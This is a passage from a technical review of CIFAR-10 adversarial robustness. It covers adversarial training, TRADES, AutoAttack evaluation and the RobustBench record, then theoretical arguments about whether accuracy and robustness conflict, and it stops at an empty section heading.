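# Can CIFAR-10 classifiers reach 80 per cent or human-level adversarial robustness, and what limits them?

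## The benchmark, the record and the two targets

An adversarial example is an input that someone has altered slightly so that a machine-learning classifier gives it the wrong label. With images, the change is usually too small for a person to notice. Adversarial robustness is a classifier's ability to keep giving the right label despite such changes. Szegedy and colleagues described neural networks' vulnerability to adversarial examples in 2013. In *RobustBench*, Croce, Andriushchenko and colleagues reported more than 3,000 papers on the subject by 2021.

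Much of this work uses CIFAR-10, a collection of small pictures. The best classifier labels 99.5% of its ordinary test pictures correctly, according to *VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026). When an attacker may alter the pictures, the best figure on the field's main leaderboard is 73.71%, which Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues (2024) at Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory reached in *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies*. They call CIFAR-10 a "toy" dataset and worry that if nobody can make a classifier robust on pictures this simple, making much larger models robust may be impractical.

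### The pictures and the permitted change

CIFAR-10 contains 60,000 colour images of 32 by 32 pixels, with 6,000 in each of ten classes: airplane, automobile, bird, cat, deer, dog, frog, horse, ship and truck. Krizhevsky made it with Vinod Nair and Geoffrey Hinton as a labelled subset of the larger 80 million tiny images dataset (*The CIFAR-10 dataset*). Researchers train on 50,000 of the images and test on the other 10,000, which include 1,000 from each class. Each test image therefore counts for 0.01 percentage points, so a score of 73.71% means that 7,371 images were classified correctly.

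A computer stores each pixel as three whole numbers between 0 and 255, one each for red, green and blue. A CIFAR-10 image is a list of 3,072 such numbers. Under the usual rules, the attacker may raise or lower each number by at most 8. A red value of 120 can end up anywhere from 112 to 128, but a value of 3 can fall only to 0, because the result must still be a valid image. Researchers generally rescale pixel values to run from 0 to 1, so they write the limit as 8/255, about 3% of the full range.

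This limit is called an L-infinity budget. The L-infinity norm of a list of numbers is the largest absolute value in it, so the budget limits the size of each change but not how many values change. The attacker can shift all 3,072 numbers by the full amount, in whatever pattern does the most damage to a particular classifier. Croce and colleagues also assume a white-box attacker, one who knows the whole network, including every weight.

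Two scores follow. Standard accuracy (many papers call it clean accuracy) is the share of unaltered test images that a classifier labels correctly. Robust accuracy is the share that it labels correctly under every permitted change:

$$\text{robust accuracy} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\ \min_{\|\delta\|_\infty \le 8/255} \mathbf{1}\big[f(x_i+\delta)=y_i\big]$$

Here $n$ is the number of test images, $x_i$ is one image and $y_i$ its correct label, $\delta$ is the list of changes to its pixel values, and $f$ is the classifier. The bracket equals 1 when the classifier predicts the correct label and 0 when it does not. Because the formula takes the minimum over $\delta$, an image counts as a failure if any permitted $\delta$ causes an error. Leaving the image unchanged is also permitted, so robust accuracy cannot exceed standard accuracy.

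Robust accuracy can be much lower than standard accuracy. The public leaderboard RobustBench includes, for comparison, an ordinarily trained network with a standard accuracy of 94.78% and a robust accuracy of zero.

### Adversarial training

Nearly all the leading defences descend from one method, adversarial training, in the form that Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, gave it. Ordinary training adjusts a network's weights to make a loss small. The loss is a number that grows as the network's output moves away from the correct label; the common choice, cross-entropy, is minus the logarithm of the probability that the network assigns to the correct class. Mądry and colleagues put an attacker inside this procedure:

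$$\min_{\theta}\ \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim\mathcal{D}}\Big[\max_{\|\delta\|_\infty\le 8/255} L\big(f_\theta(x+\delta),\,y\big)\Big]$$

Here $\theta$ is the network's weights, $L$ is the loss, $\mathcal{D}$ is the distribution of images and labels, and $\mathbb{E}$ is the average over that distribution. For each image and a given set of weights, the inner maximum is the highest loss that any permitted change to the image can cause. The outer minimum is taken over the weights, to make this worst-case loss as small as possible on average. If the worst-case loss on an image is small enough, no permitted change to that image can fool the network.

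Nobody can solve either half exactly for a large network. For the inner half, Mądry and colleagues used projected gradient descent (PGD), which improves an attack in small steps:

$$\delta^{t}=\operatorname{proj}\Big(\delta^{t-1}+\alpha\,\operatorname{sign}\big(\nabla_{\delta}L(f_\theta(x+\delta^{t-1}),y)\big)\Big)$$

The attack starts from a random permitted change $\delta^0$. At each step $t$, the gradient $\nabla_\delta L$ shows whether slightly increasing each of the 3,072 numbers would raise or lower the loss. The sign function keeps only the direction, so every number with a non-zero gradient moves by the same amount $\alpha$. The projection, proj, then reduces any change larger than 8/255 to 8/255. If $\alpha$ is 2/255, a pixel value that starts unchanged and rises at every step reaches the limit after four steps. A fifth step would take the change to 10/255, and the projection would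 return it to 8/255.

For each batch, training then alternates between running the attack to alter the images and taking an ordinary gradient step on the network's weights using those altered images. On CIFAR-10, Mądry and colleagues ran seven attack steps for each image. Ten is now usual, and Bartoldson and colleagues estimate that this makes a training iteration take nine times as much computation as a normal one.

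To test whether PGD approximates the true worst case well enough, Mądry and colleagues started it from 100,000 random points around the same image. The runs ended at many different places, far apart from one another, but the losses there were nearly identical, with no outliers. They conjectured from this that no other attack that relies only on gradients would do much better, though they granted that isolated points with much higher loss could exist where gradient methods would not find them. When they trained instead against an attack that takes a single large gradient step, which needs less computation, the network overfitted to the narrow set of altered images this produces and had no robustness to PGD.

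Their CIFAR-10 network correctly labelled 87.3% of unaltered images and 45.8% of images altered by a 20-step PGD attack. They judged the second figure significant but "still far from satisfactory".

### TRADES

The objective above trains the network on altered images only. Zhang, Xing and colleagues (2019), in *Theoretically Principled Trade-off between Robustness and Accuracy*, split the problem in two. A classifier can fail on an attacked image because it had the unaltered image wrong in the first place. Or it can have the unaltered image right, but with a decision boundary (the border between two predicted classes) so close that a permitted change crosses it. Robust error is exactly the sum of these two kinds of failure. Their method, TRADES, has a term for each:

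$$\min_{\theta}\ \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim\mathcal{D}}\Big[L\big(f_\theta(x),y\big)+\frac{1}{\lambda}\max_{\|\delta\|_\infty\le\epsilon}L\big(f_\theta(x),f_\theta(x+\delta)\big)\Big]$$

The left-hand term is the ordinary loss on the unaltered image. The right-hand term penalises any difference between the network's output on the unaltered image and its output on the worst altered copy within the budget $\epsilon$. The penalty does not use the correct label $y$, so a network can learn from it on unlabelled images.

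The weight $1/\lambda$ sets how much the penalty counts. Zhang and colleagues varied it on ResNet-18, a fairly small network, and tested with a 20-step PGD attack. At a weight of 0.1, standard accuracy was 91.31% and robust accuracy was 26.53%. At a weight of 1 they were 87.01% and 44.68%, and at 5 they were 81.72% and 50.64%. Across that range, robust accuracy rose by 24 points while standard accuracy fell by nearly ten. Researchers disagree about whether every method must lose standard accuracy to gain robustness. Bartoldson and colleagues still used the TRADES loss for their record network in 2024.

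### Measuring robustness with AutoAttack

Robust accuracy is defined over every permitted change to an image, and there are far too many to check. Croce and colleagues note that calculating it exactly is NP-hard even for single-layer networks, so no known method stays practical as networks grow. Researchers instead run attacks and count the images that the classifier still labels correctly.

If an attack fails to fool the classifier on an image, either no permitted change would fool it or one exists and the attack missed it. **Accuracy measured with attacks is therefore an upper bound on true robust accuracy.** For a given network, a better attack can lower this figure but not raise it.

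For years, weak attacks misled researchers about how robust their defences were. Before 2020, researchers mostly tested their own defences, using attack settings they chose themselves. *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks* (Croce and Hein, 2020) introduced AutoAttack in response, a set of four attacks that needs no tuning. Each attack runs only on the images that the earlier ones failed to break, and an image counts as robust only if it survives all four.

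AutoAttack begins with a version of PGD that adjusts its step size automatically. It starts with large steps to explore the permitted region, and when progress stalls, it halves the step size and resumes from the best point so far.

The next attack runs the same search with a different loss. When a network is extremely confident, the gradient of the cross-entropy loss becomes so small that a computer rounds it to zero, and PGD has no direction to follow. A defence can cause this by accident, or by multiplying all its output scores by a large constant, which changes none of its decisions. Croce and Hein's loss divides the gap between the correct class's score and a rival's by a spread among the highest scores, so the constant cancels. The attack targets nine wrong classes in turn, which on CIFAR-10 is all of them.

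FAB, the third attack, instead looks for the smallest change that produces an error, and it succeeds if that change fits inside the budget. The last, Square Attack, uses no gradients. It tries random changes and keeps those that move the network's output scores towards an error, using up to 5,000 queries. It checks for defences that make gradients useless without making the classifier harder to fool.

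Croce and Hein ran the set on 49 networks from published defences, excluding those with random components. For all but one, robust accuracy was lower than the original paper had reported, and for 13 it was lower by more than ten points. A 2019 network by Wang and Zhang shows why one attack is not enough. Its reported robust accuracy was 66.9%. The first attack in the set left it at 69.62% when run alone, which would have seemed to confirm the claim. The second left it at 29.73%, and all four together left it at 26.93%.

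Adversarial training held up much better. Mądry and colleagues' network fell from a reported 47.04% to 44.04%, and Zhang and colleagues' from 56.43% to 53.08%. These drops of about three points suggest the original tests were somewhat weak but not misleading.

Certified defences also provide a lower bound on robust accuracy, because they come with a mathematical proof that no permitted change can alter the label of certain images. One such network on RobustBench classifies 32.64% of the test images correctly under AutoAttack, and a proof covers 32.24%, so its true robust accuracy is known to within half a point. But its standard accuracy is only 44.73%. The leaderboard gives no such proof for any of the leading networks, so their figures are based only on the failure of attacks.

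### The record

RobustBench ranks defences by these tests. Its maintainers run AutoAttack themselves instead of relying on researchers' numbers. They also invite adaptive evaluations, which are attacks designed for a particular defence. If any outside test gives a lower figure than AutoAttack, the leaderboard shows it in a separate column as the best known robust accuracy.

The benchmark by Croce and colleagues excludes classifiers whose gradients are generally zero, classifiers with random components, and classifiers that solve an optimisation problem each time they label an image. They argue that such designs often make standard attacks fail without making the classifier much more robust, and that there is not yet a reliable standard test for them. Excluding these designs makes the results more trustworthy but the list of defences less complete, which they acknowledge as a possible bias.

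The table shows the record from 2017 to 2024, as listed on the leaderboard on 2 April 2026. It adds four papers to those already introduced: Carmon and colleagues' *Unlabeled Data Improves Adversarial Robustness* (2019), Gowal and colleagues' *Uncovering the Limits of Adversarial Training against Norm-Bounded Adversarial Examples* (2020), Wang and colleagues' *Better Diffusion Models Further Improve Adversarial Training* (2023), and Peng and colleagues' *Robust Principles* (2023). All seven networks are WideResNets, which are convolutional image classifiers, or close variants of them. The two numbers in a network's name give its depth in layers and its width relative to a basic model.

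| Year | Defence | Network | Standard accuracy | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2017 | Mądry and colleagues | WideResNet-34-10 | 87.14% | 44.04% |
| 2019 | Zhang and colleagues (TRADES) | WideResNet-34-10 | 84.92% | 53.08% |
| 2019 | Carmon and colleagues | WideResNet-28-10 | 89.69% | 59.53% |
| 2020 | Gowal and colleagues | WideResNet-70-16 | 91.10% | 65.87% |
| 2023 | Wang and colleagues | WideResNet-70-16 | 93.25% | 70.69% |
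| 2023 | Peng and colleagues | RaWideResNet-70-16 | 93.27% | 71.07% |
| 2024 | Bartoldson and colleagues | WideResNet-94-16 | 93.68% | 73.71% |

The TRADES figure is for a budget of 0.031, or about 7.9/255, which is very slightly easier than the rest.

Progress has slowed. Robust accuracy rose by almost 22 points between the 2017 and 2020 entries, but by less than eight between 2020 and 2024, even though the last of these networks trained on 300 million synthetic images. Standard accuracy, measured on unaltered images, also rose over the whole period, so the later networks did not sacrifice it to become more robust. Bunzel calculates that the ten most robust networks average 93.65% on unaltered images, still 5.85 points below the best ordinary classifier.

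MeanSparse, an addition to the 2024 network, scores 75.28% on AutoAttack, above the record, but a stronger attack cut its accuracy to 73.10%, below that of the network it was meant to improve. Bunzel's paper of July 2026 still quotes the higher number as the best robust accuracy on this benchmark. The same paper counts 98 robust networks in the CIFAR-10 list for this budget and dates all of them between 2018 and 2024, so the top of the leaderboard had not changed for about two years. RobustBench does not list every published defence, so a higher figure could exist elsewhere in the literature.

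### Eighty per cent and human level

The question of whether classifiers can do much better has two versions, and the answers could differ.

The 80 per cent target is a round number on the ordinary benchmark, with the same 10,000 images, labels and perturbation budget. To reach it, a network would have to classify 8,000 images correctly under attack, 629 more than the record network does. The record network gets 632 images wrong before anyone alters them and another 1,997 wrong only after AutoAttack changes them. If a successor made the same 632 clean errors, it would have to classify just under a third of those 1,997 images correctly under attack. The pace of the last few years gives little reason to think that the remaining images are easy.

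"Human-level" is harder to define than the 80% target, because the human score depends on how people are tested and how their answers are marked. Bartoldson and colleagues estimate that people would score near 90% on the altered images, but AutoAttack made those images to fool their network. A classifier faces changes computed against itself, and nobody can compute gradients through a person in the same way. Bartoldson and colleagues acknowledge that their numbers do not show how people would do if they were themselves the target. The time allowed also matters. They cite earlier work by Elsayed and colleagues in which altered images from non-robust networks fooled people only when they had to answer quickly. If an altered picture of a horse now looks like something else, a person who reports what is visible is marked wrong under the benchmark's rules, and it is not obvious that this should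 count as a human error.

Researchers give four explanations for the gap between the record and either target. The first is that accuracy and robustness conflict in principle, so some of the gap would remain however good the classifier. The second is that there are too few training images and the networks are too small. The third is that the methods are wrong, and that different architectures or defences would succeed where adversarial training of WideResNets has stalled. The fourth is that the benchmark is flawed. Croce and colleagues describe budgets like 8/255 as thresholds within which an image's true label should stay the same, but if some altered images no longer show their labelled class, no classifier should be expected to score 100%. More than one of these explanations could be true. Bartoldson and colleagues, for instance, found that more computing power and better data help, called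 for more efficient algorithms, and concluded that the attack rules are flawed. How much weight each explanation deserves depends largely on the highest robust accuracy that any classifier could have on these images, and on how much data and computing power it would take to reach 80% by scale alone.

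## The argument that accuracy and robustness conflict in principle

Adversarial training usually lowers a network's standard accuracy. Tsipras, Santurkar and colleagues (2018) measured the loss on CIFAR-10 in *Robustness May Be at Odds with Accuracy*. With ordinary training, their network had a standard accuracy of 92.20%. Adversarial training lowered this to 89.64% with perturbations of up to 2/255, 86.54% with 4/255 and 79.57% with 8/255. Robust accuracy at 8/255 was still only 41.93%. Mixing unaltered images into every training batch raised standard accuracy at 8/255 to 84.72% but lowered robust accuracy to 37.56%.

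A loss like this could come from the training method, a shortage of data, or the classification problem itself. In the last case, better training would not remove it. Some researchers argue that a robust classifier must give up standard accuracy, others that no classifier can be very robust, and both groups have proved theorems. Most of these theorems are about invented data, so they show only that a conflict can exist. Whether CIFAR-10 has such a conflict depends on whether its images are like the invented data.

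### A problem with a proven trade-off

Tsipras and colleagues devised a problem simple enough to solve exactly. Each input has a label $y$, which is $+1$ or $-1$ with equal probability, and $d+1$ numerical features. The first feature equals $y$ with probability $p$ and $-y$ otherwise. Each of the other $d$ features follows a normal distribution with mean $\eta y$ and standard deviation 1, where $\eta$ is small.

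One of these weak features is almost useless for predicting the label, but their average predicts it well. The average has mean $\eta y$ and standard deviation $1/\sqrt{d}$. If $\eta = 3/\sqrt{d}$, the mean is three standard deviations from zero, so the sign of the average gives the correct label 99.9% of the time.

With 3,072 weak features, one for each number in a CIFAR-10 image, $\eta$ is about 0.054. An attacker who shifts every weak feature by $2\eta$, or about 0.11, can move its mean from $\eta y$ to $-\eta y$, and their average then gives the wrong label 99.9% of the time. The first feature is always $+1$ or $-1$, so a shift of 0.11 cannot change its sign.

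No cleverer classifier escapes. Let $e_a$ be a classifier's error rate on unaltered inputs whose first feature agrees with the label, and $e_d$ its error rate on those whose first feature disagrees. If standard accuracy is at least $1-\delta$, then

$$p\,e_a + (1-p)\,e_d \le \delta.$$

Now suppose the attacker shifts the weak features of an input whose first feature agrees with its label. The result is statistically identical to an unaltered input from the opposite class whose first feature disagrees with its label. The classifier labels the attacked input correctly only when it would have labelled that other input wrongly, which happens with probability $e_d$ (averaged over the two classes). By the same reasoning, it is right on an attacked input whose first feature disagrees with probability $e_a$. Therefore

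$$\text{robust accuracy} \le p\,e_d + (1-p)\,e_a \le \frac{p}{1-p}\big[(1-p)\,e_d + p\,e_a\big] \le \frac{p}{1-p}\,\delta.$$

The middle step holds because $p$ is at least one half, so $p^2/(1-p)$ is at least as large as $1-p$.

If $p$ is 0.95, a classifier with 99% standard accuracy has $\delta = 0.01$ and a robust accuracy of at most $0.95 \times 0.01 / 0.05$, or 19%. The cap rises to 76% at 96% standard accuracy and to 95% at 95% standard accuracy. A classifier that uses only the first feature achieves 95% on both measures. More training data would not raise these caps, because the bound applies to every classifier, including one built with complete knowledge of the distribution.

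Tsipras and colleagues also proved that, in this problem, a linear classifier trained in the ordinary way has standard accuracy above 99% and robust accuracy below 1%. With adversarial training, the classifier gives the weak features no weight, and both accuracies equal $p$.

This proves that accuracy and robustness conflict for some data distributions, which is how *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a text on the theory of deep learning, states the result. The conflict arises because $p$ is set below 1, so the first feature, the only robust one, is sometimes wrong. If $p$ were 1, that feature alone would give 100% on both measures. Tsipras and colleagues acknowledge implicitly assuming that no classifier for their problem is both robust and very accurate. Nobody has established what corresponds to $p$ in CIFAR-10.

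The model is also less discouraging about the 80% target than the 19% figure suggests. Robust accuracy cannot exceed standard accuracy, which together with the bound gives robust accuracy a ceiling of $p$. A classifier can therefore reach 80% robust accuracy in this problem whenever the robust feature is right at least 80% of the time, but it cannot also have the highest standard accuracy.

An obvious objection is that people seem to recognise objects both accurately and robustly. Tsipras and colleagues reply that people score below machines on some benchmarks, possibly because the machines use fragile patterns that people ignore. Under the model, ignoring such patterns would lower accuracy.

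The evidence from CIFAR-10 is mixed. Tsipras and colleagues found that adversarial training could improve standard accuracy when there were few training images, mostly on MNIST (a set of small greyscale images of handwritten digits), but that robust networks fell behind ordinary ones as the training set grew. *Understanding and Mitigating the Tradeoff Between Robustness and Accuracy* (2020) reports that on CIFAR-10 the gap in standard accuracy between the two kinds of training narrowed with more labelled data. This suggests that the gap could vanish with infinite data, though that is a long extrapolation from 50,000 images. The record network of 2024 has a standard accuracy of 93.68%, higher than the 92.20% that Tsipras and colleagues got from ordinary training. The two networks are not directly comparable because they differ greatly in size and training data, but the newer result does show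 that robustness does not have to bring the 12.6-point loss of 2018.

### Natural error and boundary error

Zhang and colleagues located the conflict in the position of the decision boundary. In symbols, their split of robust error into natural error (mistakes on unaltered inputs) and boundary error (correct answers that a permitted perturbation can overturn) is

$$R_{\text{rob}}(f) = R_{\text{nat}}(f) + R_{\text{bdy}}(f).$$

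Boundary error makes up about three quarters of the record network's failures under AutoAttack.

The equation holds for every classifier and does not imply a conflict, since both terms could be zero. The terms conflict only when the data are such that reducing one increases the other. Zhang and colleagues gave an example in which inputs are drawn uniformly from the interval from 0 to 1. The interval is divided into segments of length $\epsilon$ with alternating negative and positive labels, and the attacker may move an input by up to $\epsilon$.

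A classifier that follows the labels exactly has no natural error. But every input is within $\epsilon$ of a segment with the other label, so the classifier's boundary error, and hence its robust error, is 100%. The most accurate classifier in this example is therefore the least robust. A classifier that always predicts "positive" is wrong half the time, but no attack can change its prediction, so its robust error is 50%. No classifier has a lower robust error, so robust accuracy in this example cannot exceed 50%.

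The conflict depends on how close together the classes are. If each segment were $20\epsilon$ long, an attacker could succeed only near the ends, on about 10% of inputs. If empty gaps wider than $2\epsilon$ separated the segments, a boundary in the middle of each gap would bring both errors to zero. The example applies to CIFAR-10 only if images from different classes lie within about $2\epsilon$ of each other, which researchers can measure.

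Two recent papers study much broader families of data, again with two classes. *On the tradeoff between robustness and geometric accuracy in adversarial training* (Morris, Murray and Stinson, 2026) compares the robust classifier's decision boundary with that of the Bayes classifier, which has the lowest possible error on unaltered inputs. It proves that the distance between the two boundaries grows at most in proportion to $\sqrt{\epsilon}$, or to $\epsilon$ when the Bayes classifier is regular enough. Earlier proofs of incompatibility assumed that the classifier came from a simple family, and Morris and colleagues argue that a rich enough family allows robustness with a limited loss of accuracy. Their result limits how far the boundary moves, but the loss of accuracy also depends on how many images lie between the two boundaries.

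*Nonparametric Classification under Adversarial Attacks* (2026) gives a less favourable result about how quickly a classifier's excess error (its error beyond the unavoidable minimum) can shrink as a limited sample grows, in the worst case over a family of distributions. For a certain range of attack sizes, no learning method can achieve the best possible rate both on unaltered inputs and under attack. This conflict does not depend on one contrived example, but a worst-case result does not show whether CIFAR-10 is one of the difficult distributions.

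### Patterns that networks use and people do not see

In *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features*, Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019) looked for the weak features of the Tsipras model in real images. They define a feature as any function $f$ that turns an image $x$ into a number. With two classes labelled $y = +1$ and $y = -1$, a feature is useful if it correlates with the label, meaning the average of $y f(x)$ is above zero. It is robustly useful if the average stays above zero when an attacker makes the worst permitted change to each image. A useful feature that fails this test is non-robust. It helps classify ordinary images, but an attacker can make it point to the wrong class.

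Their first experiment tried to remove the non-robust features from CIFAR-10. They adversarially trained a network and recorded the activations in its second-to-last layer, from which it computes its answer. For each training image, they took another training image at random and altered it over 1,000 gradient steps until it produced nearly the same activations as the first. They then gave the altered image the first image's label. The altered image should contain the features that the robust network uses, while anything else in it came from the random image and is unrelated to the label. For comparison, they repeated the procedure with an ordinarily trained network.

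They then trained new networks on each altered set using ordinary, non-adversarial training and tested them on the original test images. Their attacks limited the L2 norm of the change, which is the square root of the sum of the squared changes to each value. Changing every value in a CIFAR-10 image by 8/255 gives an L2 norm of about 1.74, so the robust accuracies below, measured at limits of 0.25 and 0.5, are not comparable with those on the leaderboard.

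| Training images | Training method | Standard accuracy | Robust accuracy, L2 0.25 | Robust accuracy, L2 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | Ordinary | 95.25% | 4.49% | 0.0% |
| Original | Adversarial | 90.83% | 82.48% | 70.90% |
| Built from the robust network | Ordinary | 85.40% | 48.20% | 21.85% |
| Built from the ordinary network | Ordinary | 87.68% | 0.82% | 0.0% |

Changing only the training images raised robust accuracy at a perturbation size of 0.25 from 4.49% to 48.20%. Ordinary training does not always produce a fragile network, so some of the fragility must come from patterns in the data.

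The second experiment tested whether non-robust features are enough by themselves. Ilyas and colleagues made a change of length at most 0.5 to each training image so that an ordinary network assigned it to some other class, then relabelled the image as that class. The new training set looks mislabelled to a person, because a dog with the label "cat" still looks like a dog.

Networks trained on these pictures still did well on the original test images with their true labels. When the new classes were random, test accuracy was 63.3%, compared with 10% for guessing. Robust features might explain a little of this, since the alteration could shift them towards the new label, and Ilyas and colleagues cite an analysis by Gabriel Goh that found a small effect of this kind. In another version, the new label was always the next class in the list, so the visible content of each picture consistently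 pointed to the wrong answer. Test accuracy was still 43.7%. This result is stronger evidence that invisible patterns in CIFAR-10 predict the label, because visible content could only have lowered the score.

Ilyas and colleagues come closer than the toy models to showing that accuracy and robustness conflict in CIFAR-10 itself. The images contain fragile patterns that help with classification, and ordinary networks use them, but a robust network cannot.

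But losing a useful pattern does not have to reduce accuracy. A picture of a ship may contain both a visible hull and a fragile pattern associated with ships, and a classifier could identify the ship from the hull alone. Accuracy and robustness conflict only if some images cannot be identified from their robust features, and neither experiment tested for that. The 85.40% in the table is not an upper limit, because the robust network that supplied those features reached 90.83%. Ilyas and colleagues themselves describe a problem, very similar to their theoretical model, in which ordinary training finds an accurate but fragile classifier while robust training finds one with perfect accuracy and robustness.

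They also acknowledge that adversarial examples can have other causes, since Preetum Nakkiran constructed some that do not use non-robust features. *Adversarial Examples Are Not Real Features* (2023) challenges the claim that non-robust features are useful. It argues that if they were as useful as natural features, networks should be able to learn good general representations of images from them alone, not merely match them to labels. This objection affects how one should describe the features, but the 43.7% accuracy is still far above chance.

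### Errors close to almost every point

Other arguments are based on the geometry of high-dimensional spaces, where a region can have very low probability and still be close to nearly every point. This phenomenon is called concentration of measure. If a classifier's errors form such a region, it can classify almost all inputs correctly even though a small change to almost any of them would cause an error.

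Gilmer, Metz and colleagues (2018), in *The Relationship Between High-Dimensional Geometry and Adversarial Examples*, demonstrated this with two spheres in 500 dimensions, one of radius 1 inside another of radius 1.3. They trained a network on 50 million points to classify which sphere a point was on, and it made no errors on 20 million new points. But a gradient attack along the inner sphere found errors at an average distance of 0.18 from a random point. By comparison, the closest two of 10,000 random points on that sphere were 1.25 apart.

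Their explanation starts from the fact that almost all of a high-dimensional sphere lies near its equator, wherever the equator is drawn. A random point's height above the equator approximately follows a normal distribution with standard deviation $1/\sqrt{n}$, where $n$ is the number of dimensions. With 500 dimensions, the standard deviation is 0.045.

Now suppose a classifier gets 1% of the sphere wrong. The shape that keeps this 1% as far as possible from the other points is a round cap at the pole. But to cover 1% of the sphere, the cap has to reach down to 2.33 standard deviations above the equator, a height of only 0.10. Most points are near the equator, so most points are near the cap. In general, if a classifier has accuracy $a$ on the inner sphere, the average distance to its nearest error is at most of the order of

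$$\frac{\Phi^{-1}(a)}{\sqrt{n}},$$

where $\Phi^{-1}(a)$ is the number of standard deviations below which a share $a$ of a normal distribution lies. The networks that Gilmer and colleagues trained came close to this limit, even though their designs were very different.

The theorem assumes that points are spread evenly over a sphere, that the attack is limited by its length, and that the classifier makes some errors. It therefore doesn't apply to a classifier that makes no errors, and such a classifier can be robust. The two spheres are 0.3 apart, so a boundary halfway between them is 0.15 from every point. Gilmer and colleagues found that one simple network learned a perfect solution from an unlimited supply of training points, but not from a million. *A Spectral View of Adversarially Robust Features* (2018) gives another robust classifier for the same problem, based on a graph that links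 nearby points. High accuracy and robustness are therefore compatible on the spheres, and the vulnerability comes from the last few errors.

Real images do not fit the first assumption well either. Gilmer and colleagues described a hypothetical set of errors on MNIST that had a probability of 1% and lay at an average distance of 6.59 from the images. The errors of an ordinary network, which got 0.7% of images wrong, were only 1.3 away on average. Handwritten digits vary much more in some directions than in others, so errors far out along a direction of high variation can be both rare and distant. Robustness could therefore improve considerably before standard accuracy had to improve too. Gilmer and colleagues add that, even if similar theorems hold for real images, robustness would still be possible but would require classifiers that generalise better.

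Dohmatob (2018), in *Limitations of Adversarial Robustness*, extended the argument beyond spheres. He assumes that the distribution $\mu$ of each class satisfies a condition due to Talagrand: for every other distribution $\nu$ with a density relative to $\mu$,

$$W_2(\nu,\mu) \le \sqrt{2\sigma^2\,\mathrm{KL}(\nu\,\|\,\mu)}.$$

The left side is the root-mean-square distance that probability must be moved to turn one distribution into the other, and KL (the relative entropy) measures how different the two are. Normal distributions and uniform distributions on spheres satisfy the condition. $\sigma$ corresponds to the natural noise in the class.

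Under this condition, a classifier with error rate $e$ on a class becomes vulnerable once the attacker can make changes longer than $\sigma\sqrt{2\log(1/e)}$. If the error rate is 1%, this threshold is about $3\sigma$, and if the attacker can make changes of about $5\sigma$, robust accuracy on the class is at most 14%. By comparison, if each image in the class consisted of 3,072 independent values with standard deviation $\sigma$, a typical image would lie about $55\sigma$ from the class average.

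Dohmatob also states a version for L-infinity attacks, in which the threshold is smaller by a factor of $\sqrt{n}$. This version cannot hold for every classifier. Suppose each input consists of 3,072 independent normal values with standard deviation 1, and a classifier errs only when the first value exceeds 2.33, which happens 1% of the time. The formula gives a threshold of about 0.055. But even if an attacker can change every value by up to 0.2, the classifier fails only when the first value was originally above 2.13, which is true of 1.7% of inputs.

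The version for length does hold, but its strength depends on $\sigma$, which must be at least as large as the spread of the class in its most variable direction. Pixels in a photograph tend to brighten and darken together. If all 3,072 values in a class rose and fell together with a standard deviation of 0.1, $\sigma$ would be at least 5.5, and the threshold at a 1% error rate would be a length of about 17, whereas the longest change within the CIFAR-10 budget is 1.74.

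For images whose pixel values run from 0 to 1, Shafahi, Huang and colleagues (2018), in *Are adversarial examples inevitable?*, proved a theorem with a different assumption: no image, or small region of images, may be too probable. Let $U_c$ be the highest probability density of class $c$, on a scale where 1 means that every possible setting of the pixels is equally likely. For any classifier that assigns at most half of all possible images to class $c$, a random image from the class is either already misclassified or open to attack with probability at least

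$$1 - U_c\,\frac{e^{-2\pi\epsilon^2}}{2\pi\epsilon}.$$

The formula is the same for L2 and L-infinity budgets. It can give a strong guarantee for L2, where $\epsilon$ can be 10 or more for large images. At an L-infinity budget of 8/255, the fraction is about 5.04, so even with $U_c$ at its minimum of 1, the theorem's lower bound on the probability is −4.04, which is uninformative because a probability is never negative. Shafahi and colleagues point out this weakness and show that it isn't due to a loose proof, since some sets of images behave almost exactly as the formula allows.

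They also give a tighter version for a classifier that assigns a tenth of all possible images to each class, but it limits robustness at 8/255 only if $U_c$ is below about 11.5. If the density were 1 everywhere, the images would be random static. Photographs of ships are a tiny fraction of all possible pixel settings, so their density must be far higher than 11.5 where it is not zero.

Shafahi and colleagues have evidence that CIFAR-10 is harder than some other datasets. They enlarged MNIST digits to 56 by 56 pixels, giving each image 3,136 values, close to CIFAR-10's 3,072. CIFAR-10 classifiers were still far easier to fool than those for enlarged MNIST, with or without adversarial training. They attribute this at least partly to a lower fundamental limit, because CIFAR-10 pictures are more varied and so less concentrated. The comparison rules out the number of dimensions as the explanation,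 but it doesn't establish where CIFAR-10's limit is, because it measures particular networks and better ones could narrow the difference. Shafahi and colleagues call the question of whether adversarial examples are inevitable "ill-posed" because the limit depends on the dataset, the attacker's strength and how changes are measured.

Fawzi, Fawzi and Fawzi (2018), in *Adversarial vulnerability for any classifier*, avoided the problem of densities by making an assumption about how images arise. They suppose that a generator turns a list of $d$ independent, normally distributed numbers into an image, and that it does so smoothly: moving the list by a distance $t$ changes the image by at most $Lt$, in whatever norm one chooses. If no predicted class covers more than half of the images, then for any classifier the share of images within $\eta$ of a different prediction is at least

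$$1 - \sqrt{\frac{\pi}{2}}\;e^{-\eta^2/2L^2}.$$

With $\eta = 2L$ this is 83%. After rescaling, a typical image has a size of about $\sqrt{d}$, so if $d$ is 10,000 and $L$ is 1, a change of about 2% of the image's size is enough. Unlike the results for spheres, the theorem also covers a classifier that makes no errors.

The bound's generality is also a reason for caution, because it counts every change of prediction, including those where the true class changes too. A generator that can turn a cat into a dog smoothly must produce images in between, and even a perfect classifier has to change its answer somewhere among them. How much the bound limits CIFAR-10 classifiers depends on how smooth a generator of CIFAR-10 images would have to be, which must be estimated numerically.

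Fawzi and colleagues note that the theorem would apply to people too. If natural images came from a smooth generator with many inputs, small changes would fool human viewers on any classification task. If human vision is robust to such changes, natural images do not come from a generator of that kind, and the theorem's limit on robustness does not apply to them.

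## The argument that CIFAR-10 allows both

The distance between CIFAR-10's classes determines whether it has the conflict between accuracy and robustness in Zhang and colleagues' example of alternating segments. Yang, Rashtchian and colleagues (2020) measured the distances in *A Closer Look at Accuracy vs. Robustness* and concluded that the trade-off is not inherent in the data. They attribute the lost accuracy to current training methods.

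### The distance between classes

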